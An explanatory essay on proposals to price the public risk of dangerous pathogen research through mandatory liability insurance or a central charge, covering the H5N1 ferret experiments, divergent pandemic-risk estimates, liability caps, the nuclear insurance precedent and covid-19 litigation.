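# Pricing the public risk of dangerous research through mandatory liability insurance

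## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

Some experiments carry a small chance of killing very large numbers of people who have no part in them. Mandatory liability insurance for dangerous research is a proposal to make laboratories and their funders pay for that chance in advance. Its fullest statement is *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), a short article in *Health Security* by three researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group. They proposed that a risky project's budget should include its expected damage, calculated by multiplying the probability of each harmful outcome by its cost and adding the results. Laboratories could cover this sum by buying compulsory insurance against claims from the public or by paying a central charge,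 set by a public body before the work starts.

### Bird flu in ferrets

The proposal grew out of a dispute over influenza experiments. H5N1, a bird flu, often kills the people it infects but spreads poorly between them. In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published experiments in which a few engineered mutations let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Defenders expected the results to help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that the published methods would help someone make a weapon. Fouchier had described the new strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". According to *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an ethics review that the US government commissioned,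 the government's biosecurity advisers first wanted the methods left out of print, then approved revised papers in full. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such work from January 2012 to February 2013.

The argument intensified again in 2014, after a series of mishaps at US federal laboratories. None involved experiments of this kind, but they reduced confidence in laboratory safety generally. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Farquhar and colleagues call the experiments covered by this pause "gain-of-function research of concern".

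During the pause, the government gave Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, a $1.1 million contract to weigh the risks of the research against its benefits, and the firm delivered 1,001 pages in December 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a University of Minnesota news report. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described the team's accident model, which multiplies the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the outbreak escapes local control and by the consequences of a global outbreak. Most of the results were comparisons. For instance, work with pandemic influenza was about a tenth as likely to cause a laboratory infection as work with seasonal influenza, because it takes place under stricter containment. A modified influenza strain that spread like a pandemic one and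 killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified.

Gryphon described the benefits without quantifying them. It judged experiments that make vaccine viruses grow faster "uniquely critical" to vaccine production and found that other experiments "inform" decisions about preparedness, but it did not estimate how many lives the work might save or how likely it was to save them. Casagrande had told the government's advisers that the data would not support numerical estimates. The advisers' working group accepted this as perhaps the best anyone could do, but it observed in a draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that nobody could directly compare a given project's risks and benefits on this basis.

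### Who pays when something escapes

Farquhar and colleagues treated the deadlock as a problem of externalities, the costs and benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. A grant budget lists salaries and equipment but not the risk that a project imposes on the public, so a reviewer has no particular reason to count that risk. Suppose two projects promise equally good science and each asks for $1 million, but one also carries $500,000 of expected damage to outsiders. Their budgets are the same, but the public in effect pays a third of the riskier project's true cost. The proposal sets out to remove this implicit subsidy, which the safer project does not receive.

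They argue that existing safeguards do not close the gap. Laboratory safety rules focus on staff and the immediate neighbourhood, which made sense when nearly all the harm was local. The rules are poorly suited to research where most of the expected harm comes from one very rare, very large accident. Journals also stop little at the publication stage. A 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals found none that reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

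The article's example of the public paying for the damage is Pirbright, a site in Surrey shared by the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine company, Merial. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared in cattle nearby. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the prime minister, reported that the virus had most likely leaked from the site's drainage pipes into the soil and been carried out on vehicle wheels. The disease reached eight premises, and the last European export restrictions stayed in force until the end of December. Defra, the UK's environment and farming department, estimated its own costs at £47 million and the livestock industry's at £100 million.

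Farquhar and colleagues' statement that prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show negligence by a specific party is incomplete, and misleading for some of the farmers. Fourteen farmers brought a civil claim against the two operators and the department. In the High Court ruling on costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, Tugendhat (2009) records that the operators paid seven farmers who had lost animals in the cull everything they claimed. The operators admitted no liability, and each defendant believed that any fault lay with one of the others. The other seven farmers had lost no animals to the cull and sued over the economic effects of the outbreak. Tugendhat dismissed their claims. Old Square Chambers (2009), a set of barristers, notes that these claims failed in negligence, in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English rule that can impose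 liability for dangerous things that escape from land even when nobody was careless. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2009) explains that the operators owed no duty to prevent purely economic losses, and that courts fear allowing unlimited claims.

So farmers with dead cattle recovered their money despite the confusion over who was at fault. The uncompensated losses came from closed markets and halted livestock movements, and Cotton-Barratt, in early notes on the proposal, attributes most of the damage to trade barriers. A law that only removed the need to prove negligence would probably have left much of this loss uncompensated. Cotton-Barratt also suggests that a laboratory expecting to pay might have taken stricter precautions. That is possible, but regulation got the drains repaired, because the minister made the work a condition of Merial's new licence. When a faulty valve released virus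 into the drains again that November, the improved pipes contained it.

### The case for pricing only the risk

The central argument starts from the observation that the risks of dangerous research are easier to estimate than its benefits. An analyst can list the steps that must all occur before an accident causes a pandemic: a worker catches the virus, passes it on outside, and the outbreak outruns the health authorities. The analyst can then estimate the probability of each step from accident records and models of disease spread. Nobody can list the steps that lead to a benefit, since researchers run an experiment partly because they do not know what it will show. When scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later credited the work with helping in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, a use that no one could have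 listed in advance.

Grant committees already rank proposals of unknown value by scientific merit and weigh that merit against the cost. Under the proposal, an independent assessor would estimate the risk in money, and the project's budget would include that figure alongside salaries and equipment. The committee would then decide as usual whether the science is worth the total, without anyone having to put a number on its benefit. Scientists would still judge the science, but risk specialists would judge the risk. The public would have a say, through legislatures and courts or through an accountable agency, in how heavily a given harm should count. A laboratory that found a safer method would reduce the cost of its project.

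Taxpayers already carry the risk of dangerous research through the agencies that deal with disasters, but those agencies have no say over which experiments go ahead. The plan would turn this large, irregular and hidden expense into a predictable one, paid by the people whose choices determine it. The added cost would shrink research if funding stayed the same, which the authors did not want, so they suggested that governments might raise life-science budgets to match.

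The proposal would still require comparing risk with benefit. A committee that rejects a project because the risk charge doubled its budget has decided that the benefit was not worth the risk. It has made that decision by professional judgment instead of in a consultant's report, and that may well be the better way to make it.

### How much easier are risks to estimate?

Two early risk estimates cast doubt on the premise that risks are easier to estimate than benefits. Selgelid quotes a comparison of them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used data on infections in high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. Fouchier started with the same data, allowed for the special precautions in the H5N1 work, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Some of the gap may reflect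 real differences between laboratories, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

Gryphon's report did not settle how large the risk was. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, a critic's reading of the accident chapter, shows how the team estimated the absolute risk of a pandemic. The team knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza, so it assumed that three had gone unnoticed, or 0.15 a year. In its model, about 2% of infections start a local outbreak and about 20% of local outbreaks become pandemics, so about 0.4% of infections lead to a pandemic. That gives 0.0006 pandemics a year, or one in roughly 1,700 years. Gryphon's published range was one in 750 to 5,000 years. The estimate is proportional to the number of infections assumed, and Klotz thought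 three was too low.

Ratios between viruses do not have this weakness, but they cannot go into a budget. The proposal needs the absolute estimate, which is the number Gryphon was least sure of. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), the working paper that preceded the article, called this estimate tentative and noted that Gryphon "did not fully support" it. The article warns in general terms that such estimates are highly uncertain, but it credits Gryphon with successfully producing one and omits the caveat that Gryphon did not fully support it.

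The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, as the authors accept. Casagrande calculated that if a theft or similar act covertly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. That is a good reason to take biosecurity risk (the risk of misuse) as seriously as biosafety risk (the risk of accident), but it doesn't show how often such acts will happen, and the government's advisers saw no way to estimate that.

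The benefits are not always so uncertain. Faster-growing vaccine strains have a fairly definite use, and the advisers would have welcomed an attempt to quantify their benefits. Some of the uncertainty also applies to both risks and benefits. Lipsitch and a colleague objected that ferret results might not carry over to humans, which would weaken the case for the supposed benefits. Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, replied that the same doubt would then apply to the risks.

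With accidents, people can still at least see which number is missing and argue about it, as Klotz does with the three infections. Farquhar and colleagues defend explicit estimates on similar grounds, arguing that they bring disagreements into the open and restrain people's poor instincts about small probabilities. That is a good reason to publish an estimate, but an estimate used to charge a laboratory needs to be more reliable, because the bill could change a thousandfold depending on which expert is chosen.

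### The good that research does to others

Research also benefits people who never paid for it, and it seems unfair to bill scientists for the harm they might do to outsiders without crediting them for the good. Cotton-Barratt concedes this in his notes and answers that research gets public funding for precisely this reason. The 2017 article adds that reviewers already count some of the wider benefit as part of scientific merit, and that British assessments also include social impact.

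This answer works well for grant-funded research. Public money rewards the wider benefits of safe and dangerous projects alike, so it doesn't correct the advantage that dangerous projects gain when their risks are left out. The answer works less well for private laboratories, which would also need insurance under the proposal in the notes. A company developing a vaccine with its own money would pay for the risk but receive no grant for the public benefit, so pricing the harm alone could discourage worthwhile work.

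### From one route to two

The oldest version of the proposal consists only of an insurance scheme. Cotton-Barratt posted it in 2014 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in the Global Priorities Project's notes *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*. Dual-use research is work whose results or materials can be used for both good and harm. The law would require every laboratory doing potentially catastrophic dual-use research to insure itself, and would hold it liable only for simple, direct consequences, such as the release of a virus made there. The notes set aside government risk analysis because officials would have to repeat it for every new field and politics might distort it. When a commenter warned that enacted policies seldom resemble what economists designed, the reply was that insurance is comparatively robust,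 because if the work is safe, somebody should be willing to cover it cheaply.

By March 2016 the order of ideas had changed, and the working paper began with the goal of including an independent estimate of expected damage in the cost of each project. It treated insurance as one way to do this. The other was the central charge, based on the kind of government analysis that the notes had set aside. The authors still worried about politics, but a fee that laboratories pay in advance works even when no court could trace an attack to a particular experiment, and Gryphon had by then concluded that misuse deserved as much attention as accidents. The authors recommended starting only with the experiments under the funding pause, and wrote that they were not in a position to decide between insurance and the charge.

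The 2017 article widened the subject again, to dual-use research in general, with H5N1 as the case study. It also made a weaker claim about the results. The working paper says experiments should get funding "precisely when the benefits outweigh the costs", while the article says decisions should improve if the prices are right and the scheme is cheap enough to run. The article favours neither insurance nor the central charge overall, finding insurance better suited to accidents and the charge better suited to misuse. The call for compulsory insurance that some people attribute to the article comes from the 2014 notes.

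## How would the risk of an experiment become a price?

### The insurance route, step by step

To require insurance, a legislature must first decide which experiments need cover, and that line is hard to draw. In mid-2026 the White House barred federal funding for seven categories of gain-of-function research, including work that might help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that the policy seems to apply to every pathogen rather than a fixed list. Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, told reporters that it could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. A vague insurance law would leave scientists unsure whether they needed cover and insurers unsure what they had agreed to cover, just as a vague ban leaves scientists unsure what they may do.

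The same law makes the laboratory strictly liable, so it must pay for harm its work causes even if nobody was careless. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose that the legislature class the research as an "inherently dangerous activity", a label that already brings strict liability for other hazardous work. They thought many common-law courts might apply the label to this research without a new statute. The law also has to list the harms it covers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest including damage to health and perhaps leaving out lost tourism and terrorism. That list could determine most of the price. An escape like the one at Pirbright, where closed markets did much of the damage, would cost an insurer far less if the law left out trade losses.

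The laboratory must then buy cover before it starts the experiment. An insurer looks at the plan and the containment, estimates how likely claims are and how large they could be, and quotes a premium. It can attach conditions, such as a particular type of safety cabinet, and charge less when a laboratory adopts safer equipment. It also sets a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the laboratory must pay. The deductible limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. The laboratory includes the premium in its grant budget. If the virus escapes, the people it harms claim against the laboratory, and the insurer pays them.

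### Why liability alone is not enough

Even unlimited liability would not fully deter a university from careless research, because the university could not pay all the damages a court could award. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell modelled how people behave when they could be liable for more than they own. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, and so engages in too much risky activity and takes too little care. Such a person also has little reason to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the model, a party that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a cautious one buys none unless its assets exceed a certain level, which is the case for making insurance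 compulsory.

The gap is much wider for catastrophic research. Take a university with $2 billion in assets that runs an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected damage is $10 million. The university can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2,000. Many universities also insure themselves, setting money aside instead of buying a policy, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that these universities' financial planners may never examine the risks of a particular experiment.

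Strict liability makes this problem worse than a negligence rule would. A laboratory that takes proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, so even a fairly poor one gains a lot by taking care, whereas under strict liability care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Negligence is so hard to prove that the proposal needs strict liability, which makes the insurance requirement more important.

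A compulsory premium makes people pay for a risk before any harm occurs. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person can lose only the $100,000, so their expected liability is $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. A policy for $500,000 costs $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm and still affordable.

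Whether the policy also makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. If it can, a step that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $500. If it can't, the policy weakens the motive to be careful, and in Shavell's 1986 model compulsory full cover then leads to no care at all. An insurer can check that a laboratory has bought airtight cabinets, but will find it much harder to check whether a tired technician follows the protocol. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that insurance would not make scientists reckless, because any scientist involved in a deadly accident would suffer so badly in other ways. That is plausible for recklessness, but less so for small lapses that nobody expects to matter.

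Shavell also notes that compulsory insurance can exclude people whose activity is worthwhile but who cannot afford the premium, particularly when the benefits are not financial. Most academic laboratories are in this position because their results earn them little, so their grants have to cover the premium.

### The central charge

The second route replaces the insurer with a public body. This body commissions an assessment much like Gryphon's, but one that leaves out the research's benefits, and estimates the absolute probability of each harmful outcome. It then converts the expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which analysts derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's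 *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the value for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The laboratory pays the resulting charge before the experiment begins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thought the money should most naturally go to the public health and disaster agencies that would deal with a catastrophe, with some of it perhaps covering the assessments. They left open whether a country should keep the whole charge, since a pandemic would also kill people elsewhere.

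Converting the risk into money requires choices that epidemiology can't settle. When the US consumer-safety agency proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure, the economist Kip Viscusi objected in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. A charge for pandemic risk would also require deciding whether to value deaths abroad at the American figure. Insurers can leave these choices to legislators or judges, because they only have to predict what courts will award.

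### Which route gives the better price?

Farquhar and colleagues see the profit motive as the main advantage of insurance, because an insurer, unlike an agency, eventually loses money if it charges too little. They also expect insurers to allow for the "winner's curse", in which the company that wins a customer by quoting the lowest price is often the one that most underestimated the risk. The profit motive probably helps less here than in ordinary insurance. Car insurers see thousands of claims a year and quickly learn when their prices are wrong, but an insurer of pandemic research could undercharge for decades without receiving a claim.

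The central charge is more vulnerable to political pressure than insurance premiums are. Laboratories would lobby for low estimates and opponents for high ones, and either side might succeed because the assessment involves so much judgment. Lobbyists could still try to influence the insurance law, especially the list of covered harms, but they would find it harder to influence the premium for each project.

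The central charge works much better for deliberate misuse, because nobody has to trace an attack to a particular laboratory. Under the insurance system, victims of a virus built from a published method could sue for years and still lose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a possible remedy called "market share" liability, in which a court divides the damages among the parties that might have contributed. Setting the central charge still requires an estimate of how often misuse will happen, and the government's advisers saw no way to make one.

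Economic theory suggests using both. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, compared a tax on harmful activity with liability for the harm. The tax can reflect only what the state can observe, so it gives injurers no reason to take precautions the state can't observe. Liability rewards precautions without requiring the state to estimate risk, because a court only has to measure the harm that occurred. But it works badly when injurers are likely to escape lawsuits. In Shavell's model, the best policy makes injurers fully liable and taxes only the expected harm that lawsuits would miss. For dangerous research, that would mean insurance for accidents and a charge for misuse. Farquhar and colleagues present the two as alternatives, but their argument doesn't rule out combining them.

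The model leaves out the judgment-proof problem, which matters here because once a laboratory needs an insurer, somebody has to estimate the risk in advance under either liability or a tax, and liability loses much of its advantage. Shavell also points out that a party can often pay a tax on expected harm when it could not pay for the actual harm. A tax can therefore be based on the full expected harm from a catastrophe, while an insurer facing a liability cap would charge only for losses below the cap.

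### An illustrative project

Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is one-millionth of $10 trillion, or $10 million, so the full cost is $11 million. The assumed pandemic is fairly small. At $14.2 million a life, $10 trillion corresponds to about 700,000 deaths, not counting economic disruption.

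Suppose the team could answer the same question with a method that is ten times less likely to cause a pandemic but costs another $500,000 in staff and equipment. The expected damage falls to $1 million.

| | Original method | Safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage | $10 million | $1 million |
| Full cost | $11 million | $2.5 million |

A funder who looks only at direct costs will prefer the original method. With the risk in the budget, the safer method costs less than a quarter as much as the original, and it would remain the better choice even if it added nearly $9 million to the direct cost. On direct cost alone, the funder would also choose the original proposal over a harmless project of equal merit that costs $3 million. Once the budget included the risk, the funder would prefer the harmless project to the original proposal, but would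 prefer the safer version to both.

### Two estimates for the same kind of work

The example depends on knowing that the chance is one in a million, but the two early estimates for the ferret experiments differed by a factor of millions because each side calculated them differently.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started with US reports of accidents involving dangerous pathogens. Four people were infected during 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models of influenza, one such infection had a 5% to 60% chance of causing a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives their estimate that each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing such an outbreak. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's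 population, and they assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their own inputs, with a population of 7 billion, give about 17 million to 1.6 billion.

Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, recalculated the risk for his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as below one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for prompt antiviral treatment. With ten people in the laboratory, that gives less than one infection in a million years. He started with the same 5% to 60% chance of onward spread, then divided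 it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because of quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

Fouchier gave no death toll and considered the one in the earlier paper unrealistic. The table applies the same toll and $14.2 million per death to both estimates, and treats the onward transmission in his estimate as a pandemic.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
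|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | under 1 in a million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 2.5 to 30 in a million |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |
| Assumed deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | the same |
| Yearly price per laboratory | $24 billion to $23 trillion | $600 to $680,000 |

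The low ends of the price ranges differ by a factor of about 40 million. A factor of roughly 2,000 comes from the infection rate. Fouchier counted no infections instead of four, assumed a smaller staff than the average laboratory in the data, and then allowed for equipment, vaccines and drugs. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from onward spread, and half of the steps in that part of his calculation are guesses. If he were right about infections but wrong about every reduction in spread, his lowest price would rise from $600 to about $12 million a year.

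In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby focused their criticism on these steps. They argued that vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and that the factors for equipment and quarantine were arbitrary. They also objected that Fouchier had counted some of the protection from vaccines and treatment twice, because the original infection rate came partly from workers who already had them. They added that the lack of viral infections in the data did not justify his upper limit, because the data included many laboratory-years of work on bacteria.

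Their most damaging point is that Fouchier's safeguards depend on each other. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, however well it works in the other nine cases. Vaccinating the staff also does nothing when the virus infects someone elsewhere. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it contained a dangerous flu virus.

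These objections make Fouchier's figure very hard to believe, but they don't establish the higher one. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that enhanced laboratories may be safer than the ones in their data, that the virus might spread poorly in people, and that it might kill fewer than 1% of those infected. They called their calculation illustrative and also listed reasons it might be too low, including weaker standards in some other countries. Dividing Gryphon's tentative estimate among the roughly 100 laboratories in its model gives about six in a million per laboratory-year, which is between the two figures, though most of those laboratories handled seasonal flu.

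The potential death toll remains a separate dispute. In *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments*, Klotz (2015) complained that Fouchier had never addressed his calculation of potential fatalities. An insurer needs an estimate of the toll to set a premium, even though a laboratory can argue about risk without giving one.

### What could anyone do with such a range?

The lowest price based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is 24,000 times the direct cost of the $1 million project. No funder would pay that, so the price would effectively ban the project. The lowest price based on Fouchier's figures would be a negligible part of the project's budget. An insurer could respond to this uncertainty by basing its price on a risk near the higher estimate or by refusing cover, but a public body would have to choose a number.

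An assessor could start by weighting the estimates by how much it believed each one. The highest estimate can dominate the result even if the assessor considers it very unlikely. Suppose the assessor is 99.9% confident in Fouchier's lowest price and gives the $24 billion figure only a 0.1% chance of being right. The weighted price is still about $24 million a year, nearly all of it from the high estimate. Fouchier's figure could set the price only if the assessor were almost certain of it, and the quarantine assumption is too weak to justify that. The charge would then depend mainly on how much weight the high estimate deserves, which is still a matter of judgment but a much narrower question than which estimate is right.

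In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) drew a different lesson from the "widely divergent estimates". They proposed judging experiments by the importance of the scientific question, with more important questions justifying more risk. This is a sensible way to rank the science, but a committee using it would still have to know roughly how much risk it was accepting.

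Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already rely on implicit risk estimates. A committee that approves an experiment at its direct cost has in effect priced the public risk at zero. If the estimate is explicit, critics can find the factor of 100 and ask for evidence. Regular blood tests of staff, for instance, would show how many infections go unnoticed and could change the price a great deal.

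### Budgets, categories and accident reports

If governments raise life-science budgets to offset the premiums, they have to put the extra money into the general research budget, so that a funder who chooses a safer project can spend the savings on something else. If they refunded each laboratory's premium instead, dangerous projects would again look as cheap as safe ones. The plan is affordable only if the premiums are moderate, because no plausible increase in research spending would offset $24 billion a year for each laboratory.

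Assessing every project separately would be slow and expensive, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting one price for each broad category of similar work. With category prices, intelligence agencies might also contribute information about misuse that they would not normally share. But a laboratory would save nothing by being safer than the rest of its category, which is the problem Shavell found with taxes that ignore precautions. Fouchier's laboratory, for example, would pay as much as one with open-fronted cabinets. Defining the categories partly by containment would restore some of the incentive to be safer, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that assessors could make the prices more detailed over time.

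If reporting an accident raised a laboratory's premium, laboratories would report fewer accidents, and Lipsitch and Inglesby already describe underreporting as normal around the world. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, or having a public assessor ignore recent accidents. But accidents are among the best evidence of how careful a laboratory is, and an insurer that cannot use them must rely on inspections and equipment lists, which reveal little about daily habits. To limit this loss, the reports could be used to update the price for the whole category, but not for the laboratory that made them. Each laboratory would then have little to lose by reporting, and the estimates would still improve.

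## Would insurers, courts and laboratories behave as the plan needs?

### Losses too large to insure

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, and that the public would bear the rest of the cost. They therefore suggest a liability cap, a legal limit on what the laboratory or its insurer must pay. They name no figure, but they expect a "sufficiently large" cap to make laboratories more cautious, even though premiums would not reflect losses above it.

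The illustrative project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic shows roughly how large the cap would have to be. Its expected damage is $10 million. A $10 billion cap would cut the insurer's expected payout to $10,000, removing 99.9% of the price. An uninsured university with $2 billion in assets already had an expected loss of $2,000, so compulsory cover would raise that only fivefold, to $10,000.

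The cap also reverses the funder's choice between the two methods.

| | Original method | Safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Expected payout under a $10 billion cap | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost in the budget | $1,010,000 | $1,501,000 |

The safer method now saves $9,000 in premiums but costs $500,000 more to run. The cap would have to exceed about $556 billion for the safer method to be cheaper overall, which is most of the capital that the world's reinsurers hold.

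A cap matters much less when most of the possible losses fall below it. The Pirbright outbreak cost the government and farmers about £147 million, which an insurer could have covered in full. A laboratory working on animal diseases, or on human ones that health authorities can usually contain, could therefore pay close to the right price.

Many projects carry both kinds of risk. Suppose the illustrative project also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a local outbreak that cost $1 billion. That adds $100,000 of expected damage, all of it insured, so the expected payout rises to $110,000, while the true expected damage is $10.1 million. The insurer would have some reason to reward better cabinets, because they prevent local outbreaks as well as pandemics, but almost no reason to reward a precaution that matters only in a pandemic, such as choosing a strain for which countries already hold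 a vaccine. At $14.2 million a life, about 700 deaths would use up the $10 billion of cover, so an experiment that could kill 100 million people would cost no more to insure than an equally accident-prone one that could kill a thousand.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that regulators would still have to control the most extreme risks. The central charge could also cover losses above the cap. In the original example, the laboratory would buy insurance for the first $10 billion and pay a charge of $9.99 million for the rest. But the public assessor would then set nearly all of the price, and the insurer's profit motive, the main argument for insurance, would apply to only a thousandth of it.

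The market would also be very small. Expected payouts for a hundred projects like this one would total $1 million a year, but insurers would be exposed to a $10 billion loss. Building a model of the risk could cost more than anyone would earn from it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise the models. They point out that insurers already price terrorism and pandemics, but acknowledge that compulsory cover for environmental damage had trouble keeping a healthy market. Terrorism cover is a mixed precedent, because it depends on government backing in both the United States and Britain.

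### The nuclear precedent

Insurers once refused to cover nuclear power for the same two reasons, and the US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all the reactor operators share the excess, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond the combined total, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining costs.

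When Farquhar and colleagues wrote, the shared layer came to more than $10 billion. Since 2024, the private layer has been $500 million a site and each reactor has been liable for about $158 million of the shared layer, for a total of roughly $16 billion across both layers. Operators have never had to pay into the shared layer. Insurers paid about $70 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

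The Act is good evidence that a legislature can create a market that insurers had refused to enter. It also simplifies claims, because victims know in advance where the money will come from and operators must give up their usual legal defences after a sufficiently serious release. Giving up those defences comes close to strict liability, which is what Farquhar and colleagues say the Act imposes.

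The US nuclear liability scheme is weak evidence that mandatory insurance gets the price of risk right. Congress wanted to get a nuclear industry started, and it capped operators' liability partly to attract companies. Farquhar and colleagues warn that protecting operators from costs above the insurable amount can encourage excessive risk. They also object that operators do not have to set aside money for their contributions, so the industry as a whole carries a large uninsured risk. Those contributions would be due just after a major accident, when regulators might have closed other reactors too.

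Laboratories would find a pool harder to sustain than power companies would. If the roughly 100 laboratories in Gryphon's model had to raise $10 billion after an accident, each would owe about $100 million. A power company can try to recover such a sum from its customers, but a university laboratory depends on grants. A pool would at least give its members a reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' mistakes.

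Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer way to raise the money. Investors put up the full sum at the start and receive interest for taking the risk. If the specified disaster happens, their money pays for the damage; otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. This solves the problem of unfunded promises, but it's expensive when the disaster is very unlikely. If investors wanted an extra 1% a year, a $10 billion bond covering 100 projects like the example would cost $100 million a year, against expected payouts of $1 million. Most of the price would be payment for tying up capital, and would hardly change if one laboratory became safer.

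The bond also needs a clear trigger. The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 that paid out based on measures such as deaths and the spread of an outbreak. They paid out in April 2020, after covid-19 had spread around the world. A bond for laboratory accidents would also need proof that the outbreak started in a laboratory, which is harder to establish than a death count.

### Strict liability in the New York courts

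An insurer pays only once somebody can show that the laboratory is liable. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors thought that many common-law courts might apply strict liability to this research without a new statute. Lawsuits over covid-19 suggest that they were too optimistic, at least about New York.

In *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, people who had caught covid-19 or lost relatives to it sued EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, and several individuals. EcoHealth had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where the plaintiffs alleged the virus originated. A trial court in Rockland County dismissed every claim. LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit) quotes the court's reasons for rejecting strict liability. The court held that scientific research carries no high risk of injury, laboratory accidents are rare, and reasonable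 care can remove the risks. It also held that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research and that the value of coronavirus research was "not outweighed by any risks".

The court was judging scientific research in general. Blasting with dynamite, the textbook example of an activity subject to strict liability, would also look fairly safe if a court judged construction work as a whole. The rarity of accidents is also a weak reason to reject strict liability when the concern is a rare accident that could kill millions.

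The point about reasonable care is more awkward for future plaintiffs. Someone suing a laboratory will usually want to argue that it was careless, in case strict liability fails. But that argument implies that proper care would have prevented the harm, which gives a court a reason to reject strict liability. The McKinniss court used the plaintiffs' own allegations against them in this way.

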